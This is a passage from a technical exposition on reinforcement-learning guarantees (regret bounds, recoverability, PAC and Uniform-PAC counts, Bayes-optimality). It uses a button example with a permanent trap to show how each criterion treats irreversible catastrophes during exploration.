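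Randomizing the first action doesn't help. If the agent takes $\alpha$ with probability $p$, its expected regrets in the two environments are $pT$ and $(1-p)T$. They add up to $T$, so one of them is at least $T/2$. Nothing the agent does after the first action matters, so this covers every policy. The high-probability form also fails for any $\delta$ below one half, because in one of the two environments the agent goes to hell with probability at least one half.

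So a theorem can guarantee sublinear regret only if it excludes pairs like this one or assumes the agent has a source of information besides its own trials.

### The diameter

Jaksch and colleagues exclude them with a quantity called the diameter. The diameter $D$ of a Markov decision process is the largest average number of steps needed to get from any one state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. It is finite exactly when the process is communicating.

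Their algorithm, UCRL2, learns any process with $S$ states, $A$ actions per state and a finite diameter. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Under mild conditions on the sizes, for any algorithm there is a process with these parameters in which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$.

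The bounds depend on the diameter because it limits the loss from a mistake. An agent that tries a bad action may land in a bad part of the process and then need up to $D$ steps on average to get back. Jaksch and colleagues remark that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds.

Even without traps, a useful guarantee can take a very long time to apply. With 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 10, the regret bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step, with 95 per cent probability, after about 130 billion steps. With a diameter of 1,000, it takes about 1.7 quadrillion. These are worst-case guarantees, and the algorithm may learn far sooner. A single state that is very hard to leave is enough to raise the diameter, even if a sensible agent would have no reason to go near it. The guarantee weakens as escape from that state gets slower, and disappears if escape is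 impossible.

UCRL2 also shows how an algorithm can explore when its designers assume that traps don't exist. It keeps track of all the processes that fit its data reasonably well, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and acts as if that one were real. This rule, called "optimism in the face of uncertainty", is sensible in a communicating process because an agent that was too optimistic earns less than it expected, corrects its estimate and returns to better states.

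In the button example, the same rule leads the agent to press the button. Before the first press, no data rule out the possibility that the button gives a reward of 1 forever, so the agent presses it once it is confident that ordinary work earns less than 1, if not before. In the bad environment, that press ruins the agent. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover that environment.

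Other exploration methods also assume a communicating process. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) gives a high-probability regret bound under this assumption for an algorithm related to Thompson sampling, and the bound again includes a factor of $D$.

### Recoverability

Leike works with environments that may have no repeating states at all, so he can't ask whether the agent can return to where it was. He asks instead whether past mistakes still matter. An environment is recoverable if

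$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi^*_\nu}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\right]-\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\right]\right|\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Here $\pi^*_\nu$ is the optimal policy for $\nu$. Suppose one agent follows it from the beginning, and another behaves as badly as possible for $t-1$ steps and then switches to it. The condition is that as $t$ grows, the second agent's prospects become as good as the first one's.

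Leike's Theorem 5.33 shows that a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there. The theorem also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

The idea of the proof is fairly simple. Asymptotic optimality says that the agent eventually plays almost as well as possible from wherever it is. Recoverability says that wherever it is, its prospects are about as good as those any other policy would have reached by then. So from some step $t_0$ on, the agent's discounted future is within $\varepsilon$ of every competitor's. A lemma converts this into undiscounted reward. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2, it implies that the average regret over $m$ steps satisfies

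$$\frac{R_m}{m}\le\varepsilon+\frac{t_0+3H_m(\varepsilon)}{m},$$

where $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the effective horizon at step $m$. The last fraction vanishes as $m$ grows and leaves only $\varepsilon$, which can be as small as we like.

The theorem puts no bound on $t_0$, so it gives no rate of learning. The agent may waste its first billion steps and still have sublinear regret, as long as it can recover from them. Like asymptotic optimality, sublinear regret allows poor performance over any finite initial period, except that it also counts the losses from lasting damage done in that period.

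Recoverability is also a stricter condition than it looks. With $\gamma=0.99$, a mistake that takes ten steps of zero reward to undo can reduce value by almost 0.1, whether it happens at step one or step one million. Many ordinary communicating processes therefore fail the condition under geometric discounting. Leike's remedy is a discount function whose horizon grows roughly as the square root of $t$, so the loss from a ten-step detour eventually becomes negligible.

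Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, call the assumption unavoidable for their regret bound. Without it, an agent that discounts the future can have linear regret even if it knows the environment perfectly. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while another gives 0.4 at every step forever. With $\gamma=0.5$, the first has a value of 0.5 and the second 0.4. The optimal discounted policy therefore chooses the first, and its regret after $T$ steps is $0.4T-1$.

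Of the two button environments, only the good one is recoverable. Its best attainable value is 1 whether or not the agent has pressed, whereas a press in the bad one permanently lowers the best attainable value from 1/2 to 0. The good environment isn't communicating, because the agent can't go back to work after a press, so recoverability is in this respect the less restrictive assumption. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually presses in both environments. Its average regret per step goes to 0 in the good one and to 1/2 in the bad one.

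### Results without the usual assumptions

These theorems therefore guarantee sublinear regret only where their assumptions rule out a permanent catastrophe. Later work may have removed this restriction.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) addresses environments with states the agent can never reach. In the video game Breakout, for instance, a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid image, but no play that starts from a solid wall produces it. Optimistic algorithms keep trying to reach such states and incur linear regret. The paper's algorithm avoids this by gradually ruling out transitions it has not observed. The abstract claims efficient exploration in any finite Markov decision process without prior knowledge, but the paper still assumes that the agent can return to the start from every state it can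 reach, which excludes reachable traps.

*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still calls the communicating assumption standard, and describes the exact lower bound for such processes as a problem that had been open for decades. Most earlier lower bounds needed the even stronger assumption of ergodicity. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives a simple upper limit on the constant in that lower bound, and the limit grows with the cube of the diameter. These results are progress on how fast an agent can learn, but they don't address traps.

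Plaut and colleagues do allow traps, and they need neither resets nor a finite number of states. They sort the ways around heaven and hell into three groups: assume that all errors are recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge of the dangers, or let it ask for help. They take the last route. Their agent has sublinear regret compared with a mentor, and it consults the mentor on a vanishing share of its steps. Agent and mentor start from the same state and then each follow their own path, so this version of regret does charge for traps. (As an intermediate step they use a stricter condition, "subconstant" regret, under which the total chance of catastrophe and not just the average goes to zero as the planned run gets longer.)

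Plaut and colleagues know of two earlier papers that use help to bound regret when traps are possible, one by Maillard and colleagues and one by Kosoy. Both are from 2019 and cover finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues don't claim to refute the heaven-and-hell argument, which still applies to an agent that can learn only from its own trials.

### Severity and frequency

Even when an environment satisfies the assumptions, the guarantee bounds only the total loss, so it doesn't distinguish many small losses from a few severe ones that add up to the same amount. Dann and colleagues point out that an algorithm with the best possible regret bound may still make infinitely many mistakes of the worst kind. In their medical example, it could give infinitely many patients the worst available treatment.

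If the loss per patient is between 0 and 1, a regret bound of $\sqrt{T}$ allows a total loss of 1,000 over a million patients. An algorithm can reach that total by treating every patient slightly worse than it should, at a loss of 0.001 each, or by giving a thousand patients the worst possible treatment and everyone else the best. An algorithm that gives the worst treatment only to patients number 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on never stops making mistakes, yet its regret after a million patients is only 20.

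A patient's death is irreversible, but in this model it isn't a trap, because a new episode begins with the next patient. Each death therefore reduces total reward by at most one episode's worth. Sublinear regret is possible in the example only because this loss is bounded and the process continues.

Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome may make an algorithm that plans ahead more careful, but it doesn't improve the general guarantee. Jaksch and colleagues note that their regret bounds scale with the range of the rewards. If counting a death as a loss of 1,000 instead of 1 makes that range a thousand times wider, the bound on total regret also becomes a thousand times larger and allows just as many deaths as before.

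Adding up losses is reasonable when the losses are of the same kind, like delays or small sums of money. A company that serves a million customers may not care much whether it loses a thousand dollars in one place or across a thousand. A single catastrophe is a different concern, and a total doesn't show whether one has happened.

### The button under regret

In the button example, suppose the agent presses at step $k$. In the good environment it has lost 1/2 on each of the $k-1$ steps before the press, and in the bad one it loses 1/2 on the press and on every step after it:

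$$R_{\text{good}}=\frac{k-1}{2},\qquad R_{\text{bad}}=\frac{T-k+1}{2}.$$

An agent that never presses within the $T$ steps counts as having $k=T+1$. The two regrets add up to $T/2$ whatever $k$ is. If a policy presses at a random time, the same holds with the average of $k$ in place of $k$. So at least one of the two regrets is $T/4$ or more, and no policy has sublinear regret in both environments.

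That makes sublinear regret useless as a guide here, since the careful agent fails along with the reckless one. A natural fallback is minimax regret, which ranks policies by their regret in whichever environment is worse for them. The lowest possible value is $T/4$, and an agent attains it whenever its average $k$ is $T/2+1$. For $T=1{,}000$:

| Policy | Regret, good | Regret, bad | Chance of ruin, bad |
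|---|---|---|---|
| Never press | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Press at step 1 | 0 | 500 | 1 |
| Even chance of pressing at step 1, otherwise never | 250 | 250 | 1/2 |
| Press at step 501 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| Press at step 1,000 | 499.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Two very different policies attain the minimax value. One tosses a coin at the start, and in the bad environment it escapes ruin half the time. The other works for half the run and then presses with certainty, so in the bad environment it never escapes. Minimax regret ranks them equally because it measures ruin by the expected number of steps spent in it. That number is five hundred for both, since the first policy has a 1/2 chance of spending a thousand steps in ruin and the second is certain to spend five hundred.

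In the last row, the agent presses at the final step. This is certain to ruin it in the bad environment, yet its regret there is only 0.5, because the sum leaves out any losses after step $T$.

Requiring the same policy to do well over every horizon removes some of this. Only one policy has a worst-case regret of $T/4$ for every $T$. At $T=1$ it has to press with probability 1/2. After that, its regret in the good environment has to rise by 1/4 at each step, so the probability that it hasn't pressed has to stay at 1/2. If it doesn't press at step 1, then, it never does. This policy at least never presses late in the run, but it has an even chance of ruin on the first step.

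An agent that cares only about avoiding ruin would choose the first row, which ties with pressing at once for last place under minimax regret.

### Priors that contain traps

Bayesian regret asks for less, since the agent only has to do well on average over the prior. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the good environment. The best policy is to press at once if $p$ is above 1/2 and never to press if it is below. The resulting Bayesian regret is

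$$\min(p,\,1-p)\cdot\frac{T}{2}.$$

The Bayesian regret is linear in $T$ unless the agent was certain from the start. At $p=1/2$, every policy has a Bayesian regret of $T/4$, so the criterion does not distinguish between them.

Kosoy measures regret with discounting and asks whether it goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It doesn't here either, because the smallest Bayesian regret is $\tfrac12\min(p,1-p)$ for every $\gamma$. A prior is learnable if some algorithm brings its Bayesian regret to zero in this limit, and a prior that contains traps is in general unlearnable. However clever the agent is, it can get the information it needs only by taking an action it can't undo.

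Long delays can do similar damage even without a trap. Some published Bayesian regret bounds depend on how much worse one starting state can be than another, measured in total reward, across all the processes in the prior. Fruit and colleagues argue that this quantity is very likely infinite for most continuous priors, including standard uninformative ones, in which case the bounds may not hold.

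But some priors with traps are learnable. Suppose the button comes with a manual that reveals which environment the agent is in, and reading it takes one step and earns no reward. An agent that reads the manual first and acts accordingly loses 1 in the good environment and 1/2 in the bad one, however long the run is. The trap is still there, but the agent never has to test it. People learn about most dangers in roughly this way, from labels, warnings and other people's accidents.

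Checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. A more modest approach is to look for kinds of learnable prior that are easy to recognize. One such proposal is the "expanding safety envelope".

Each environment in the prior comes with a list of actions that are safe in it, meaning that they cause no lasting loss of value. The list must include at least one optimal action for every state. The agent begins by taking only actions that are safe in every environment in the prior. Its observations rule out some of the environments. If other actions are safe in all those that remain, the agent adds them to its repertoire and goes on exploring. Eventually it either has enough safe actions to find an optimal policy or gets stuck. It is feasible to work out in advance which of these will happen, which is not true of learnability in general.

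The scheme works well when the agent has the manual. Working and reading are safe in both environments, so the agent may do either, and by reading the manual it learns whether pressing is safe too. The scheme replaces blanket optimism with a more selective rule, under which the agent is optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with small losses and pessimistic about uncertainty it could resolve only with large ones.

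The proposal depends heavily on the prior. If the prior omits the real environment, or if a list wrongly includes a dangerous action, the agent can enter a trap while following the rules. The proposal also left open what regret bounds such an agent would satisfy. Without the manual, work is the only action that is safe in both button environments, so the agent works forever. This avoids ruin in the bad environment but results in regret of $T/2$ in the good one.

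## PAC sample complexity: counting mistakes

A regret bound limits the sum of an agent's losses, whereas a PAC (probably approximately correct) bound limits how often the agent falls short of the best policy by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. "Approximately" refers to this tolerance, and "probably" means that the limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The idea comes from Valiant's theory of learning from labelled examples. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, point out that Valiant's learner makes all its mistakes in a training phase and then settles on a good rule. A reinforcement learner acts while it learns, so they count its mistakes over the whole run. They present this as a relaxed goal because maximizing expected reward under a known prior is tractable only in highly specialized cases.

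### Episodes and unbroken runs

When learning comes in episodes, each episode counts as one mistake or none. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between the best expected return and the expected return of the policy the agent follows in episode $k$, and let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes with $\Delta_k>\varepsilon$. In the form that Dann and colleagues use, an algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC if

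$$\Pr\left[N_\varepsilon > F\big(S,A,H,1/\varepsilon,\log(1/\delta)\big)\right]\le\delta$$

for some polynomial $F$. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

Some authors use "PAC" for a requirement that applies only to the policy an algorithm returns when it stops. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) calls this "PAC for best-policy identification", and calls the mistake count "PAC for exploration". Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines PAC by the returned policy, and reports that finding a good policy in a finite MDP takes roughly $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. A learner can meet this requirement and still crash in every episode before it stops, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

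Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, defines a count for a single unbroken run. The agent never gets a reset and has to live with what Kakade calls its "youthful mistakes". The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps $t$ at which

$$V^\pi(h_{<t}) < V^*(s_t)-\varepsilon,$$

where $s_t$ is the current state. The left side is the value of the learning algorithm itself from this point on, including whatever learning it still has to do. An algorithm is PAC in this sense if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the count stays below a polynomial in $S$, $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

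Earlier definitions were less demanding than Kakade's, which applies to the agent's behavior at every step. *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation* (Strehl and Littman, 2005) describes two of them. Fiechter's assumed resets to a fixed start state, and Kearns and Singh's required the agent only to reach some state from which it could output a good policy.

### What a finite count adds

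Kakade proves that the number of mistakes need not grow with the length of the run. An asymptotically optimal agent can waste any number of steps, but with a PAC bound, a designer can calculate in advance a limit on the number of bad steps and how confident to be in that limit.

The number can be enormous. Take R-MAX, an algorithm that treats every state it hasn't explored enough as if it gave the maximum reward forever. With value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound that Strehl and colleagues give for it is roughly

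$$\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^3},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. For 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to 200 billion mistakes. Strehl and colleagues warn that such worst-case bounds may be far too pessimistic about how the algorithms behave in practice.

One safety advantage of a finite count is that exploration can end. Suppose each touch of a live wire has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent that must keep touching it forever has no chance of surviving, while an agent that can stop after 20 touches has about an 82 per cent chance. The proofs usually require many more trials than that, though still a finite number.

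### What the count leaves out

Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't limit when the algorithm acts poorly, or how poorly. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a delivery robot makes one mistake whether it takes a slow route and loses 0.06 of its value or drives off a cliff and loses everything. A designer could raise $\varepsilon$ to 0.9 so that only near-total losses count, but then the bound wouldn't limit how often the agent loses 0.8.

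In an unbroken run, falling off the cliff adds few mistakes to the count for another reason. The benchmark $V^*(s_t)$ is the optimal value from the robot's current state, so after the fall the robot is compared only with policies that also start at the bottom, as it is under asymptotic optimality. No policy can earn anything there, so the robot makes no further mistakes. Kakade says that the guarantee concerns only the states the agent "happens to visit".

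This is also why PAC bounds don't need some of the assumptions that regret bounds do. Kearns and Singh's original guarantee assumed ergodicity, and Kakade's version drops the assumption. Strehl and colleagues consider it an advantage that their bounds, unlike regret bounds, don't depend on the diameter, which may be hard to determine in advance. But the regret theorems rule out traps by assuming a finite diameter. The PAC theorems allow traps because they count the step into one as a mistake, but not the time spent there.

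Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, take this generality a long way. For any finite class of $N$ environments, with no restriction on what the environments are like, they give an algorithm that is near-optimal on all but about $N\log^2 N$ steps with high probability. Heaven and hell form such a class, with $N=2$. No agent can guarantee sublinear regret there, but an agent that goes to hell on its first step makes only one mistake by this count. (For infinite classes, uniform bounds depend on whether the class is compact, which roughly means that finitely many environments can approximate all the others.)

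Strehl and Littman also propose average loss, which compares the best value from the current state with the rewards the agent actually receives, rather than with its expected future reward. An agent that goes to hell on the first step loses 1 on that step and nothing afterwards, so its average loss over a million steps is one millionth.

The definition also places no condition on a fraction $\delta$ of runs. Dann and colleagues use this freedom in their proofs, where some of the algorithms play the worst possible policy in every episode with probability $\delta$. The mistake bound often grows slowly as $\delta$ shrinks. If the bound is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$, reducing $\delta$ from one run in twenty to one in a million makes it about 4.6 times larger. Whether a smaller $\delta$ makes the agent safer depends on what counts as failure. In the button example, a smaller $\delta$ makes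 ruin more likely.

### A deadline for pressing the button

An agent that presses the button at step 1 makes one mistake in the bad environment and none in the good one. An agent that never presses makes no mistakes in the bad environment, but in the good one its value is 1/2 below the best attainable at every step, so it makes infinitely many mistakes for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2.

In the good environment, a PAC agent can therefore never press in at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs. It can't tell the environments apart before it presses, so it also presses with probability at least $1-\delta$ in the bad one. Its chance of avoiding ruin there is at most 5 per cent when $\delta=0.05$, and at most one in a million when $\delta=10^{-6}$.

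The finite bound also sets a deadline. Let $g$ be the expected value of $\gamma^J$, where $J$ is the number of steps left before the press, with $g=0$ if the agent will never press. Before the press, the agent's shortfalls in the two environments are

$$\Delta_{\text{good}}=\tfrac12(1-g),\qquad \Delta_{\text{bad}}=\tfrac12 g.$$

They always add up to 1/2, so if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4, at least one of them exceeds $\varepsilon$. Every step taken with the button still unpressed is therefore a mistake in at least one of the environments. Suppose the agent may make at most $F$ mistakes in each environment. If it hasn't pressed the button after $2F$ steps, then counting the step it now faces, it has made at least $2F+1$ mistakes across the two environments, and so more than $F$ in at least one. The bound may fail with probability $\delta$ in each environment, and these probabilities can add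 up, so the agent must press within its first $2F$ steps with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the counts are:

| Policy | Mistakes, good environment | Mistakes, bad environment |
|---|---|---|
| Press at step 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Press at step 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Press at step 1,000 | 989 | 230 |
| Never press | Infinitely many | 0 |

Planning to press later raises the count even in the bad environment, because the agent's value reflects the coming ruin during the last 229 steps before the press, and each of those steps is a mistake too. Pressing at once has the lowest worst-case count of any policy, since no policy can avoid mistakes in both environments. A PAC bound therefore favors immediate ruin, whereas asymptotic optimality lets the agent delay it arbitrarily long.

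The standard algorithms press early. In Kakade's version of R-MAX, an agent in a state it doesn't yet know picks the action it has tried least often there, so it presses by step 2 at the latest. Strehl and Littman call the optimistic rule behind their own algorithm the "Pangloss assumption", after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes, despite a series of disasters, that he lives in the best of all possible worlds.

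### Why a PAC bound and a regret bound can conflict

PAC does not count shortfalls below $\varepsilon$, so an agent can be $\varepsilon/2$ below optimal in every episode and never make a mistake. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms behave similarly, because they stop learning once they find a good enough policy. This can matter a good deal for safety. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.05$, and the shortfall of 0.025 comes from a 2.5 per cent chance in each episode of destroying an expensive machine and losing the whole return. The agent then has only about an 8 per cent chance of completing a hundred episodes without destroying a machine, but its PAC mistake count is still zero.

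Dann and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound at a small enough $\varepsilon$ and sublinear expected regret in every environment. An example with two slot machines and two possible environments shows this. Machine 1 pays out with probability 0.55 in both environments, while machine 2 pays out with probability 0.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second.

Suppose an algorithm has a PAC bound for some $\varepsilon$ below 0.05. Then, with high probability, it must give up on machine 2 in the first environment after at most some number $N$ of pulls. In the second environment, machine 2 can produce the same outcomes by bad luck. Each failure to pay out is 0.8 times as likely there as in the first environment, and each payout is more likely, so the chance of giving up wrongly is at least $0.8^N$ times the chance of giving up in the first environment. For $N=100$ this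 factor is only about two in ten billion, but an algorithm that gives up wrongly loses 0.05 per pull forever, so its expected regret is linear. To keep expected regret sublinear, an algorithm must return to machine 2 infinitely often, which violates every finite PAC bound in the first environment.

Under the PAC criterion, an agent may eventually stop checking, which leaves a small chance that it will be wrong forever. It may never stop if the criterion is expected regret, because even a tiny chance of a permanent loss eventually outweighs any finite loss from checking again.

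Regret bounds that hold with high probability are easier to combine with PAC bounds, but neither kind of bound implies the other. A PAC algorithm may play as badly as possible for $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $C$ is a constant, and stay $\varepsilon$ below optimal from then on. Its regret after $T$ episodes is about $C/\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon T$, which is linear in $T$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$. Even with the best choice of $\varepsilon$ for a given $T$, the regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, worse than the usual $\sqrt T$. Conversely, the algorithm that gives the worst treatment only to patients 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has small regret but makes infinitely many mistakes.

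Steier writes that sufficiently tight regret analyses can be converted back into PAC guarantees. This works if the PAC guarantee covers only the policy the algorithm returns, since an algorithm with a low average loss can return one of its past policies at random. It doesn't work if the guarantee bounds the number of mistakes, as the example of ever rarer mistakes shows.

### Uniform-PAC

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger criterion called Uniform-PAC, with applications such as health care in mind. It requires the mistake bound to hold for every tolerance at once:

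$$\Pr\left[\text{for some }\varepsilon>0:\; N_\varepsilon>F\big(S,A,H,1/\varepsilon,\log(1/\delta)\big)\right]\le\delta.$$

Fixing one value of $\varepsilon$ gives an ordinary PAC bound. Convergence to optimal behaviour also follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every positive number, only finitely many episodes fall short of optimal by more than that number, so the shortfall goes to zero.

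The regret bound comes from sorting the episodes from worst to best. Suppose the mistake bound is $C/\varepsilon^2$. If the $n$-th worst episode falls short by more than $\varepsilon$, then at least $n$ episodes do, so $n\le C/\varepsilon^2$. The $n$-th worst shortfall is therefore at most $\sqrt{C/n}$. The total regret over $T$ episodes is then at most $2\sqrt{CT}$, which is sublinear. This bound holds only with high probability, because the slot-machine argument still rules out sublinear expected regret.

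Dann and colleagues construct an algorithm, UBEV, that satisfies this demanding definition in finite episodic MDPs. Earlier algorithms did not satisfy it, either because they stopped improving at a preset $\varepsilon$ or because, like UCRL2, they kept taking every action in every state infinitely often. UBEV keeps learning from new data, but its confidence intervals are narrow enough that it eventually stops taking bad actions. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) extends the approach beyond environments with a small table of states.

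Uniform-PAC still permits finitely many severe errors. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the bound is $1{,}000/\varepsilon^2$, as many as 1,234 episodes may each lose more than 0.9. In medicine, those could be 1,234 patients who get nearly the worst possible treatment. The bound is much better than an asymptotic guarantee, and it distinguishes severe errors from mild ones, but it does not protect the first patient from a severe error.

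A Uniform-PAC guarantee also doesn't control when errors happen. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that a Uniform-PAC algorithm may play a very bad policy at some late round, with "catastrophic consequences" where safety is critical. They propose a bound on the shortfall at every round $t$, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ and in the best case shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors. Algorithms that permanently discard options once the data indicate they are suboptimal can achieve this rate, but Liu and colleagues prove that optimistic algorithms can't.

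This helps the later patients, but such a bound is usually vacuous at the start. If the bound is $10/\sqrt t$ and no shortfall can exceed 1, it rules out nothing in the first hundred rounds. An agent that causes a disaster on its first attempt and behaves well afterwards can therefore satisfy it.

*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) applies the same kind of count to both lost reward and constraint violations. The agent may still violate the constraint while it learns, but large violations must eventually stop.

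Counting mistakes this way depends on episodes. Suppose the button resets each morning. An agent can press it on the first day, learn which environment it is in and act optimally from then on. It makes at most one mistake at any tolerance, so it satisfies Uniform-PAC, and in the bad environment it loses only one day. If the effect of the press is permanent, no later day starts from the same state as the first. Scoring each later day against the best play still available would just return us to the lenient benchmark for a run without episodes. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't directly apply to such runs and leave that extension to future work.

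A different approach adds safety as a separate requirement. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) defines a criterion called Safe-PAC-MDP, under which the agent must, with high probability, never take a dangerous action. The agent knows from the start which actions are immediately harmful, because they have negative rewards. It still has to learn which harmless-looking actions lead to states where every option is harmful. The criterion also compares the agent with the best safe policy instead of the best policy overall. Without that change, an agent that refused to press an untested button would be counted as making mistakes forever in the good environment.

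## Bayes-optimality: weighing ruin by a prior

Asymptotic optimality, sublinear regret and PAC bounds usually have to hold in every environment of a class. An agent that leaves the button alone fails these criteria because of the good environment, however improbable it is. Bayes-optimality instead weights each environment by its probability.

The agent starts with a prior $w$, which gives every environment $\nu$ a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximizes the weighted average

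$$V_w^\pi=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's value in $\nu$ from the first step. As observations come in, the agent revises the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability which that environment gave to the latest observation, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

A Bayes-optimal agent runs an experiment when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss and declines it otherwise. The definition has no separate instruction to explore because the average already includes whatever the agent would later gain from what it learns. The average also includes the early steps, which don't affect asymptotic optimality.

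Bayes-optimality also needs no assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes. If there are finitely many actions and observations, a best policy exists for any prior, including priors with traps that no algorithm can learn. The best policy may not be very good, however. If the prior puts equal weight on heaven and hell, every policy has value 1/2, so all of them are Bayes-optimal.

### The button under Bayes-optimality

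Let $b$ be the prior probability of the bad environment. Combining the values from the two environments gives

$$V_w=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2b)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}q_n\gamma^n.$$

If $b$ is below 1/2, the agent should maximize the sum by pressing at step 1. If $b$ is above 1/2, it should never press. At exactly 1/2, all policies tie. Waiting never helps, because the agent learns nothing from working and $b$ stays where it started. An agent with $b=0.999$ therefore works forever, while Thompson sampling with the same beliefs eventually draws the good environment and presses.

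So Bayes-optimality can require the agent never to press, whereas asymptotic optimality never requires this here. But it can also require great risk, since at $b=0.49$ the agent presses at once even though it believes there is a 49 per cent chance that pressing will ruin it forever. The payoffs make this reasonable, because ruin is only as much worse than ordinary work as heaven is better.

Someone who considers ruin much worse than that has to change the payoffs. Suppose that ruin gives a reward of $-L$ per step instead of 0. Pressing is then worth $(1-b)-bL$, and it beats working if

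$$b<\frac{0.5}{1+L}.$$

| Reward per step after ruin | The agent presses if the probability of ruin is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 |
| −9 | 1 in 20 |
| −99 | 1 in 200 |
| −499,999 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An agent that refuses a one-in-a-million risk therefore needs an $L$ of about 500,000. The criterion doesn't supply this number, and it doesn't supply $b$ either. A designer who gets the penalty right but underestimates the danger by a factor of ten ends up with an agent that accepts ten times the intended risk. (Whether a fixed limit on risk should override the whole calculation is a separate question.)

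The change in payoffs looks smaller when the rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $L=499{,}999$, ruin becomes 0, heaven stays at 1 and ordinary work becomes 0.999999. Never pressing then loses a millionth in the good environment. A PAC criterion with $\varepsilon=0.05$ allows that loss, so it no longer requires the agent to press. Asymptotic optimality still does, because it requires even a gap of a millionth to shrink to zero.

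Safe sources of information show how the agent decides what to find out. Suppose the button comes with the manual described earlier, which takes one unrewarded step to read and reveals the environment. With ruin at 0 again, the three options are worth

$$\text{work: }\tfrac12,\qquad \text{press unread: }1-b,\qquad \text{read first: }\gamma\left(1-\tfrac{b}{2}\right).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent reads if $b$ is between about 2 and 99 per cent. Above that range it just works. Below it, the agent presses without reading, because such a small chance of permanent ruin doesn't justify losing one step's reward. With $L=99$, it reads unless $b$ is below about one in ten thousand.

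### Ignorance and chance

A Bayes-optimal agent treats its own ignorance the same way it treats real randomness in the environment. Suppose there is only one possible environment, which the agent knows, and in it a biased coin makes the button ruinous with probability 1/4. Pressing is then the optimal policy and has zero regret. By Kosoy's definition it isn't a trap, because no other action has a higher expected value.

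Now suppose the coin landed before the agent existed, so that there are two environments and the agent gives the bad one a probability of 1/4. The odds are the same, and the Bayes-optimal policy is still to press. But the regret in the bad environment is now $T/2$, and the Bayesian regret over both is $T/8$. Kosoy makes this point about a panel with a heaven button and a hell button. Whether the panel contains a trap depends on which uncertainty we assign to the agent and which to the world.

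Bayes-optimality depends only on an agent's average performance under the prior, so this choice doesn't affect which agents are optimal. That is an advantage, but it also means the criterion can't be used to require that an agent do well whatever the world is like.

### An agent that stops experimenting

A slot machine can illustrate an agent that explores for a while and then stops, which the button can't because it allows only one experiment. At each step, the agent either works for a reward of 1/2 or pulls a machine that pays 1 or nothing. The machine pays with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. The agent begins with equal weights on the two environments and $\gamma=0.99$.

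Each payout multiplies the odds in favour of the better machine by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so the best choice depends only on how far the failures outnumber the payouts. The Bayes-optimal policy is to pull until the failures outnumber the payouts by six, and then to work forever. At that point the agent still gives the better machine a probability of about 8 per cent, but that is too low to justify more pulls, which would probably go on losing 0.1 each.

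If the machine is the worse one, the agent gives up within its first 100 pulls in about 97 per cent of runs. The agent is still following one fixed policy, in Cohen and colleagues' sense.

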